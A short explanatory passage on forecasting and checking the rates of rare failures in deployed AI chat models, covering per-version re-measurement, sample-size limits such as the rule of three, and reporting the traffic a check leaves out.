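A new model, system prompt, tool or filter can change the factor, so the developer has to measure it again after each change. If the developer models old and new results together, it should give each version its own rate and let data from older versions influence that rate only as far as past versions have resembled each other. If it treated all versions as one product, a large body of old data would outweigh the first failures of a new model.

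Some forecasts can't be checked because the failures are too rare. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about seven times in that sample, which is enough to show that a forecast is off by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of 1.3. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear at all. By the rule of three, the developer would have to grade about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its simulations at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

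The developer should report this limit beside the forecast, along with the failures that fall below it and any traffic the check leaves out. OpenAI's main comparison excluded business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. Reweighting a sample of riskier conversations could help estimate the rates of rarer failures, but the developer can't confirm those estimates with production data until it has graded enough real conversations to expect several such failures.
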